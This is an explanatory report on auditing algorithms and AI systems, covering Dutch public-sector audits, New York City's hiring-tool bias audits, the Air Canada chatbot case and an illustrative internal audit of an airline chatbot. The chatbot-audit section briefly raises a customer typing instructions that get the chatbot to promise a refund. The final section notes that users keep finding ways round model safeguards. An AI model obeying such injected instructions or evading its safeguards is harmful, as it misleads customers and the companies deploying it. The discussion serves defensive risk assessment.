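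The auditors could generally see the models and understand in outline how they worked, except for the passport photo checker. The identity data agency had outsourced the software's development and management without clear agreements about the algorithm. The agency did not know which variables the algorithm used, so it couldn't tell whether the software rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often than others. The Court called the algorithm a black box for the agency, although the cause was a poor contract and not necessarily the technology.

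The state secretary for digitisation promised to deal with the shortcomings. She asked the ministries' own information and privacy officers whether the six failing algorithms could stay in use meanwhile, and accepted their assurance that the risks were under control for now. Several of the organisations disputed some or all of the Court's conclusions. The Court found the replies from the police and the migration department worrying, but could only suggest that the responsible minister ask them to act.

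The audit had some influence through parliament. A week after its publication, two MPs questioned the justice minister about possible bias in the police system (*Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)*, 2022). The government later told the lower house that it was preparing guidance based partly on the Court's framework.

### AI across central government

In October 2024, the Court reported that central government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, of which 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that the government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of the systems and had entered only 5 per cent in its public register of algorithms.

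In 2026, as part of its yearly audit of the justice ministry, the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined iTrechter, a police algorithm that works with profiles. The police could give objective grounds for the characteristics in the profiles the Court examined, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. But the Court told MPs that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking characteristic puts one group at a disadvantage. Four years earlier, the Court had criticised the police for not checking their crime forecasts for bias.

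### The student grant checks

The 2022 audit of nine algorithms did not include one of the most damaging then in use, which belonged to DUO, the agency that pays student grants. DUO gave more money to students who lived away from their parents, and its inspectors visited addresses to catch those who only pretended to. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple set of rules to help choose whom to check, based on a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' home.

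Journalists noticed that nearly all the court cases about reclaimed grants involved students with a migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* put the share at 98 per cent and reported that students won one case in four. In 2023 the education minister stopped the profiling, switched to random checks and hired the accounting firm PwC to investigate. DUO separately commissioned Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit.

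Earlier work lacked hard figures on the students' backgrounds and relied on surnames. Statistics Netherlands then supplied totals by migration background for more than 300,000 students between 2014 and 2022. Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB bias analysis indirect discrimination* used these totals to show that the checks as a whole were biased against students with a non-European migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that inspectors visited these students more often even when the algorithm had given them a low risk score.

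This suggests that the rules were only part of the problem. If the algorithm alone had decided whom to visit, students with the same score should have had about the same chance of a visit. DutchNews (2024) reported that PwC found staff also chose which students to look at more closely, which led to more checks in areas where many immigrants lived. Comparing only the rates between groups, which is roughly what New York City requires of private auditors of hiring tools, would have revealed the disparity but not the staff's role in it.

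Auditors often can't get data on ethnicity, so Algorithm Audit developed a tool that works without it. The tool sorts people into groups with similar characteristics and looks for groups with unusual outcomes. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on more than 250,000 DUO students, in which the tool highlighted disparities the researchers already knew about. Human experts would still have to decide whether such a pattern amounts to discrimination.

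The government apologised in March 2024, when both reports went to parliament. That November, the education minister promised to repay more than 10,000 current and former students and set aside €61 million for this. In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination cited DUO when it advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether, Erasmus Magazine reported in *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

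Readable rules don't help much unless someone compares their results across groups. DUO's rules were about as readable as an algorithm can be, and it used them for eleven years. The minister found it worrying that nobody had evaluated the process in all that time.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid all these mistakes. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can ask applicants for bank statements or visit their homes, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to carry out fewer investigations and find more errors.

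It chose a readable type of model called an explainable boosting machine. Such a model essentially adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so an official can see how much an applicant's assets or previous benefits raised the score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It left out gender, nationality and age, and obvious stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

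The city also asked for other opinions on the project. Its data protection officer, a municipal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte, which had a €35,000 contract, all approved it. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some characteristics, including age, but still wanted it to end the experiment. They wrote in March 2022 that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

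The city tested its first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined those the model had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by a group of investigative journalists, gives these results for people with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
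|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the top three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the bottom one, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that applicants in every group would be equally likely to face a needless investigation.

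That choice involved a trade-off. The share of a group that the model wrongly flags is the share it flags multiplied by the proportion of those flags that are wrong. For non-Dutch applicants this is 53.0% × 33.3%, or 17.7%, compared with 13.7% for Dutch applicants. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure to 13.7% while still flagging 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants, only 26% of the flags on them would have been wrong, against 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants. The gap on the bottom measure would have more than doubled.

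To reduce the bias, the city changed the weight of each past case in training. It gave less weight to cases in which someone with a non-Western nationality had needed investigation, and more to similar cases involving someone with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for cases that had not needed investigation. In tests, the retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as would be expected mathematically, and the model became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

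The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The project manager wanted another year or so to improve it, but in November 2023 the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 in addition to Deloitte's fee.

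### What a readable model could settle

Anyone with the model could see what went into a score. The Pulitzer Center describes how reporters invented a welfare applicant and traced how Smart Check would assess that person. A caseworker could use the same information to discuss a flag with a real applicant, who could then correct a wrong figure for her assets.

The city found the bias by comparing the model's flags with investigators' conclusions, which it could have done just as well with a black box. Being able to read the model also didn't help explain why the bias had reversed. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was probably too low, because more than half the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold could have fixed that. The journalists found the reversal harder to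 explain, and with so few applications some of it may have been chance.

A readable model also could not show whether its training data were right. The city admitted that its labels for past cases were open to subjective interpretation, so the model may have learned caseworkers' habits along with applicants' errors. Explaining the scores could not settle which measure of fairness Amsterdam should use, or whether it should score welfare applicants at all. Those were political choices, but the city council heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start.

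The city had examined Smart Check far more thoroughly than the caseworkers it was meant to replace. Caseworkers took over again after the pilot, even though the city's analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Stopping Smart Check may still have been right, since it performed no better than they did and added new risks.

Outsiders could learn an unusual amount, mainly because the city cooperated with journalists it wasn't paying. It gave them the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. They had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The public register gives a very different impression. Its entry for Smart Check, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*,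 lists the algorithm as out of use but still claims that it assesses applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally. Those claims predate the pilot, and the entry omits its results.

### The case for public auditors

Amsterdam could have refused the journalists' tests or hired a more compliant reviewer than the benefit recipients' council. A ministry can't refuse or replace the Court of Audit, which has a legal right to information. The Court names the organisations it examines in its published findings, and it can embarrass the police because it doesn't depend on them for fees or future work.

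But the Court of Audit can examine very few systems. Its largest published test covered nine algorithms, only two of them technically complex, while its later count found 433 AI systems. Its audits also tend to come late, and journalists were the first to expose the DUO checks. The 2022 audit covered only algorithms in use, so its findings mattered to real people, but some of them had already been living with the algorithms' results for years.

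Even an early warning from public auditors may not lead to changes, because they generally can't order them. Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that the city's algorithms could produce biased outcomes. Two MPs raised the warning with the government in *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet (beiden GroenLinks)* (2021). Rotterdam later told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. A bank's model validators are in a stronger position if their management supports them, because they may have the authority to keep a model out of use.

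Legal access also helps less when the audited organisation doesn't have the answer. The identity data agency couldn't explain its photo checker because it had never secured the right to find out how the software worked. A ministry that uses a commercial language model to answer citizens' questions could be in the same position.

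## New York City's hiring audits, which require no explanation

Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor, so they often know little more about it than the Dutch identity data agency knew about its photo checker. New York City's Local Law 144 works around this by requiring employers to have an outside auditor count how often the software favours applicants of each sex and each race or ethnicity. Employers must publish the figures, but nobody has to explain them. The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, no other government had required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

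### What employers must do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. The law applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. In an example DCWP gave to auditors, staff pick ten applicants to interview, and software then removes those who aren't a "good fit".

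Software that only searches for people who haven't applied is exempt from the audits. A language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant might also be exempt, since a paragraph with no score or recommendation is arguably not the kind of output the rule covers.

The auditor can't have helped build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the client chooses and pays the auditor, a common threat to independence. The city doesn't approve or license auditors.

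An employer needs a new audit every year. It must post the audit's date, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio (explained below). At least ten business days before a tool assesses applicants who live in the city, the employer must tell them that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will consider. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The law doesn't give rejected applicants the right to learn the main reasons for the decision, as refused borrowers can.

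### The impact ratio

The law requires only one measure. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the highest share for any group.

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.40 / 0.40 = 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 24 | 24% | 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60 |

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign that a selection method may discriminate. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and the ratio alone can't establish whether a method discriminates.

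Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. DCWP's FAQ for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the audit shows, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor therefore has no standard to judge the tool against and draws no conclusion about whether it is acceptable. Accountants call this kind of work "agreed-upon procedures" and don't count it as assurance.

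The ratio alone also doesn't show whether a gap could be due to chance. If the tool in the table treated men and women alike, a gap this large would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. If it selected 10 of 25 men and 6 of 25 women, the ratio would still be 0.60, but chance would produce such a gap more than a fifth of the time. In one of DCWP's worked examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids such flukes, but it often means nobody reports a ratio for Indigenous applicants.

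### What the ratio leaves out

The software in the table might mark down anyone with a career break, or the job might require a licence that fewer of the women held. The ratio is 0.60 either way, but the employer would need to change the software in the first case and might only need to change where it advertises in the second.

The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1.00 and be useless. Auditors may use artificial test data when a tool has too little historical data, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

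The required figures don't cover disability or age either. The first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, which the New York law would not have required an auditor to check for.

Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss bias, although their own firm, Holistic AI, sells these audits. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 scorers are all men. The published ratio would be 1.00, even though an employer who interviewed only the top 20 would interview no women.

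A bigger practical problem is that many applicants don't state their sex or race, and auditors aren't allowed to infer it. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90, and there are 50 more applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 36/150, or 24 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 per cent of audits lacked demographic data for some applicants. When they applied this kind of worst case to each ratio they could, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

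### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer in autumn 2023. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell students, so it leans towards professional jobs.

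The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, or may have sent their notices by email. Others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them, or had an audit done and kept it private. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

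The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.80, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, possibly most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. The clients' lawyers may well have advised this, because a low ratio is useful evidence for anyone suing the employer. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

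Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.80. One audit can contain more than twenty ratios, some for very small groups, so the chance that at least one is low is much higher than for any single ratio. They also had trouble working out whom the figures described, because employers can pool their data and a company may post an audit based almost entirely on people who applied somewhere else.

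### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

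Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The two write for DCI Consulting Group, which also carries out these audits. DCWP could have asked the city's technology office for help but rarely did. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

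DCWP had mostly waited for complaints and received very few. State auditors tested the city's 311 hotline and found that 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline might not get many complaints, since applicants usually can't tell whether a covered tool assessed them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and another in part, and promised to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it would not commit to looking for violators unless someone complained, or to fully investigating the problems the state had found.

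DCWP may start enforcing the law more aggressively. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* told the law firm's clients to expect this under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff. The extra staff could check published audits properly, but they would still struggle to catch an employer that wrongly claims its tool isn't covered.

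In July 2026 the EEOC (2026), the federal equal employment agency, proposed ending the workforce reports that the city takes its race and sex categories from. National Law Review reported that the agency also planned to rescind its employee selection guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. New York could keep its ratio, but employers would have less reason to worry about a low one.

Other states haven't copied the audits. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies on notices to applicants instead of audits. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that an earlier version would have made employers state the core reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators dropped that requirement.

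### Naming the makers of face analysis software

Publishing results has worked much better elsewhere. The 2018 Gender Shades audit tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It named IBM, Microsoft and Face++, whose products misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos.

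All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies' error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon's software was wrong about 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and 8.7 per cent of people overall. The figures for Kairos were 22.5 and 6.6 per cent.

The auditors had no contract with the companies, used the software much as a customer would, and didn't need anyone to explain the errors. The comparison doesn't prove that naming the companies caused the improvement, because it covers only five companies and has no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos. A company could also improve on these particular photographs without improving as much on others. Still, three companies made large improvements on the weakness the audit had publicised, all within the same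 few months, so the publicity probably played a significant part.

Gender Shades had several advantages over the New York audits. It ran the same test on every company's software and had a reference answer for each photograph. In hiring, employers use different data, and nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Gender Shades also named the companies that could fix the software. New York puts the duty to audit on employers, many of whom can only complain to their vendor or stop using the tool. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some had stopped using these tools. That may not have made hiring fairer, because nobody has to audit the recruiters who replace them.

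### Counting first, then asking why

The best argument for outcome audits is that they are cheap and do not depend on the vendor's explanation. The auditor needs only a list of applicants and their results, whereas a deeper fairness audit needs more data and access. A vendor may argue persuasively that its software ignores sex, but that does not change a ratio of 0.60. The same calculation works for a points table and for a language model whose workings nobody can interpret, and anyone can compare the results if the auditors used similar data.

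Employers can avoid New York City's hiring audits by deciding that the law doesn't cover them. If two companies use identical software, one may need an audit while the other doesn't because it says its recruiters give the score less weight. *Null Compliance* proposes covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it, and collecting the audits in one place.

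Auditors are also free to do more than the law requires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide what access to get and what evidence to collect. The criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) cover the employer's governance and risk assessment as well as the required ratios.

An auditor could also ask for an explanation when the ratio is low. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a method for tracing a gap to individual decisions, which people would then review. In the example above, the auditor could rerun the 76 rejected women's applications with men's names and no other changes. If the software selected 16 of them, the names would account for the whole gap. If it selected none, the auditor could remove the career breaks and try again.

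## Internal audit of a customer-service chatbot

While a New York employer can publish its ratios without knowing how its hiring software works, a company whose chatbot gives a customer wrong information may have to show that it took care over the answer. The best-known example is probably *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers. According to a reply from the website's chatbot, someone who had already travelled could still get the reduced fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid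 full price for a ticket to Toronto that day and for a return ticket to Vancouver on 16 November, then applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member who heard the case called this "a remarkable submission", because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page, but it couldn't say why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate.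 It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total it uses, so Moffatt seems to have got C$10 too little.)

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't describe what reasonable care would have involved. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it's unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have followed a script. In that case, somebody wrote the wrong answer, and anyone who asked the same question would have received it. A generative chatbot might answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, so its owner would need more evidence to show that it had taken care, some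 of which an internal audit can provide.

### An illustrative audit

The airline, its chatbot and all the figures in the following example audit are fictional. The steps draw on two guides. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) is by COSO, a committee of five accounting and auditing associations that also produced a widely used general framework for internal control. The *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* (2024) is by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body.

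The airline rents a language model from a developer. When a customer asks a question, the airline's software searches company documents and picks the three that match best. It sends them to the model with the question and the airline's standing instructions, and the model writes a reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

The auditors first work out what to audit. COSO advises companies to list every use of generative AI, with its owner, purpose, data sources, model and importance, and to look for tools that staff have adopted without permission. The airline's list has one entry for the chatbot, under the head of customer service. The auditors divide the chatbot into parts that can fail separately: the model, the instructions, the library, the search software and the handover to a human agent, and find that nobody owns the library. They limit the audit to six months of answers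 about fares and refunds, where a mistake can cost a customer hundreds of dollars.

The auditors also need criteria, and "reasonable care" is too vague to measure. Management's only target was the share of conversations that ended without a human agent, which a chatbot can meet by giving confident wrong answers. After some argument, management agrees to four criteria, including that no more than 1 per cent of fare and refund answers may contradict the policy in force.

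The risk assessment starts by estimating how much wrong answers could cost customers. The chatbot answers 40,000 questions about fares and refunds a month. If 1 per cent of the answers are wrong, 400 customers are misinformed, and if a quarter of them act on the answer and lose C$650 each, the total loss is C$65,000 a month. COSO also recommends asking "what if" questions, such as what would happen if the developer updated the model over a weekend, or if a customer typed in instructions that got the chatbot to promise a refund. It also recommends that the company consider whether it needs generative AI for the task. A fixed paragraph, checked by a lawyer, could answer most questions about bereavement fares.

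### Tracing one wrong answer

The auditors then pick a complaint and trace the chatbot's answer from start to finish. In March a customer asked whether she could claim the bereavement discount after her trip, and the chatbot's reply gave her 90 days to do so. The auditors ask the technical team why. The team first answers that the model "hallucinated", the usual term for a language model making something up.

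According to the log, the best match in the search was a help article from 2021, when the airline still allowed late claims. The current policy ranked fourth, so the model did not receive it, because the software sends only the top three documents. The model summarised the old article quite accurately.

To check this explanation, the auditors send the question 20 times with the old article in the library and 20 times without it. The reply is wrong 19 times with the article and twice without it, so the article was the main cause but not the only one. In the two wrong replies without the article, the model had received the current policy but still offered a discount after travel, and nobody at the airline can explain why.

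The auditors can at least find out why the article was in the library. The web team had removed it from the public site in 2022, but the library was a separate copy that nobody was responsible for updating. COSO lists retrieval problems, poor data, badly written prompts and vendor changes among the root causes to look for when generative AI fails. Identifying the right cause matters because a team that blames hallucination might add a disclaimer or pay for a better model and leave the old article in the library.

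### Tests, findings and follow-up

The auditors test each criterion because one wrong answer doesn't show how often the chatbot is wrong or whether the airline would notice. They grade the results by how much harm a failure could do, how many people it could affect and how likely staff are to catch it.

| Criterion | Test | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 1% of answers contradict current policy | Fare specialists mark 300 answers picked at random | 12 wrong (4%) | High |
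| A second person checks and approves every change to the instructions, library or model version | Auditors review all 25 changes in six months | 16 had a test and an approval | High |
| Staff can reconstruct any answer from the past year | Auditors request the full record of 60 answers | 9 records lack the model version | Medium |
| Staff investigate complaints about wrong answers within five days | Auditors read 40 complaints | 37 met the deadline | Low |

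Based on the sample of 300, the true error rate is probably between 2 and 6 per cent, well above the limit. At 4 per cent, the chatbot gives 1,600 wrong answers a month. The missing approvals also get a high grade, because the next unchecked change could undo any repair.

The auditors report to the board's audit committee that the chatbot's fare and refund answers don't meet the criteria. They recommend an owner for the library, fixed paragraphs for the most costly questions, and a test after every change. They also report that two wrong answers remained after they removed the old article, and that nobody could explain them.

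That last part follows *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the Portuguese edition of The IIA's framework, which advises auditors to document what they can't see inside a "black box" and keep the board informed of the consequences. It says internal auditors will probably be able to give only limited assurance, because AI is complex and changes quickly. The IIA's English summary instead stresses reasonable assurance. Twelve wrong answers in 300 are enough for the auditors to be fairly confident that the chatbot missed its target, but they would need far more evidence to say it was reliable.

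Three months later, the head of customer service reports that the library is up to date. The auditors rerun the bereavement question and check a new sample of answers. The bereavement answers are now correct, but an old article about lost baggage has caused the same kind of error. The team had deleted one document without changing how it removes old ones, so the auditors leave the finding open.

### What the airline can and can't explain

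The auditors can insist that the airline's own staff produce, for any answer the chatbot gives, the customer's question, the documents and instructions sent to the model, the model version and the reply. COSO wants companies to keep such logs where generative AI affects something significant, and describes the goal as "traceability, not paperwork".

Staff should also have a reason for each design choice, such as having the software send three documents rather than five. If the reason is that three was the default setting, the auditors learn that nobody considered the question. Finally, staff should know the main ways the chatbot fails, how often each failure occurs and what they do about it.

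The airline can't explain why the model offered a discount after travel even though it had the correct policy. It doesn't know what text the developer trained the model on, which tests the model did badly on, or what changed in the last update. The version number in the log may not reflect every change, since the developer might alter a safety filter and keep the same number. The developer may not be able to explain the two answers either, but it could look for similar failures in its own tests and examine the model's internal activity.

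A contract can fill part of this gap. The IIA recommends that agreements with AI suppliers include a right to audit, which lets a customer or its auditor inspect the supplier's records and controls. Without this right, the airline could end up in the same position as the Dutch identity data agency with its photo checker.

A general right to audit may still not get the auditors much. The supplier could reasonably argue that it covers security records but not the model. For a chatbot, the airline would probably get more from specific promises:

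- notice before the developer changes the model, and time to test the new version before switching;
- the results of the developer's own tests on tasks similar to the airline's;
- an investigation within a fixed number of days when a wrong answer causes harm.

The airline also has to know whom the contract binds. If it bought the chatbot from a software firm that rents the model from a developer, it can audit only the software firm, unless that firm obtained similar rights from the developer. A developer with thousands of business customers is unlikely to let each of them send in auditors, and may instead offer them all the same certificate or audit report.

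If a supplier won't answer, the airline can switch suppliers. In one of the IIA's examples, a supplier gives few details about its training data. The auditors record the gap and later tell the board about biased outputs that suggest something is wrong with the data. The company then moves to a supplier with better documentation. This works only if another supplier discloses more, and switching models means testing the chatbot again.

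### Getting the technical team to act

Internal auditors generally can't order anyone to fix a chatbot, but they can put pressure on those who don't. Under The IIA's *Conformance Readiness Assessment Tool* (2024), a guide to the profession's current standards, auditors should base their judgements on facts and logic "rather than trust or belief". A technical team that says the problem has gone away therefore has to provide evidence.

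A company will typically set a deadline for a high-graded finding, assign it to a named executive and report it to the audit committee, so technical teams have good reason to argue for a lower grade. The head of customer service might say that 4 per cent is a respectable error rate for a chatbot, and may be right. The auditors can reply that management agreed to 1 per cent before anyone knew the result.

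Refusing to close a finding puts pressure on the team more slowly. The finding appears in every report to the committee until the team shows it has dealt with the cause. A clean result on a new sample might be enough, but the supplier's promise of a more accurate next model isn't.

The auditors' access to the board matters most when managers disagree with them. The audit committee can ask the chief executive why nine changes to the chatbot had no proper approval, a question that is harder to ignore than an email from an auditor. Directors can also press the auditors, and the IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* include a questionnaire that helps audit committees assess whether the internal audit plan covers AI adequately.

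Management can still decide not to fix the problem. It might calculate that compensating the customers who complain costs less than fixing the chatbot, especially as many customers will never find out that the answer was wrong. The auditors can take the matter to the board, but if the board sides with management, they have few other options. Unlike a bank's model validators, who can sometimes take a model out of use, they can't withdraw the chatbot.

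If internal auditors approved each change to the chatbot, they would later have to audit their own decisions, which is a good reason not to give them that power. The IIA's framework creates a milder version of this problem by suggesting that internal audit join the team that leads a company's AI projects. It adds that this mustn't compromise the auditors' independence, but it's hard for auditors to assess a design strictly when they helped choose it.

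Auditors may also lack the skills. An auditor who didn't know that the chatbot searches a library before it answers might have accepted "hallucination" as the explanation. The IIA doesn't expect internal auditors to be AI experts and suggests hiring outside specialists for the more technical work. The illustrative audit mostly required reading logs, repeating questions and knowing the fare rules, so a competent auditor could probably learn to do it fairly quickly, though examining the model itself would be much harder.

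The available survey evidence concerns a related skill, handling fraud that uses AI. In February 2026, The IIA (2026) reported on a survey of more than 370 senior internal audit leaders in North America, of whom only four in ten thought their teams were adequately prepared to detect or respond to such fraud. A team could be good at this and still not know how to audit a chatbot, or the reverse, but the result suggests that many audit departments are still catching up with AI.

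Auditors also face pressure from management. The standards, in force since January 2025, require auditors to show "professional courage" and the head of internal audit to support them when they report unwelcome results. But they also expect senior management to comment on internal audit's performance objectives and to join the board in assessing its head each year. The executive whose chatbot received two high grades could therefore have a say in that assessment. An audit committee that knows this can give that executive's opinion less weight.

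Customers normally never see the report. They may benefit if the airline fixes the chatbot, but they can't tell an airline with a good audit from one with none. If a customer sued, an airline that had found and removed the old article could use the audit to show reasonable care. If the airline had ignored a high-severity finding for a year, the report could help the customer, provided she could obtain it.

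### Internal auditors at the developers

A developer's internal auditors could put the airline's unanswered question to the people who trained the model. Gomez and colleagues consider how frontier developers could set up such a team to examine their most serious risks, including the risk that their models help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They divide the team's work into three levels.

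| Level | What auditors would examine | How quickly findings become outdated | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal dangerous abilities and filters reliably block harmful outputs | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Security of the weights, access to unreleased models, monitoring and incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation of concerns and power to override safeguards | Slowly | Low | Low |

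Model-level audits come closest to explaining behaviour, but their conclusions don't last because users keep finding new ways round a model's safeguards. Such audits also can't protect against theft of the weights. At the governance level, an auditor might take one release and check whether the people who approved it had seen the safety tests, and whether anyone who objected could have delayed it. The findings would stay useful for longer, but they wouldn't explain the model's behaviour. Gomez and colleagues see value in combining the three levels, because a weakness at one may show up at another.

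A developer with a major release about every 110 days would miss roughly two out of three if it audited only one a year. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules, with quick reviews or continuous checks for those that change fastest. They also favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. The developer could keep its most sensitive information with employees and give the specialists access to the rest, perhaps for a limited time or in a secure room.

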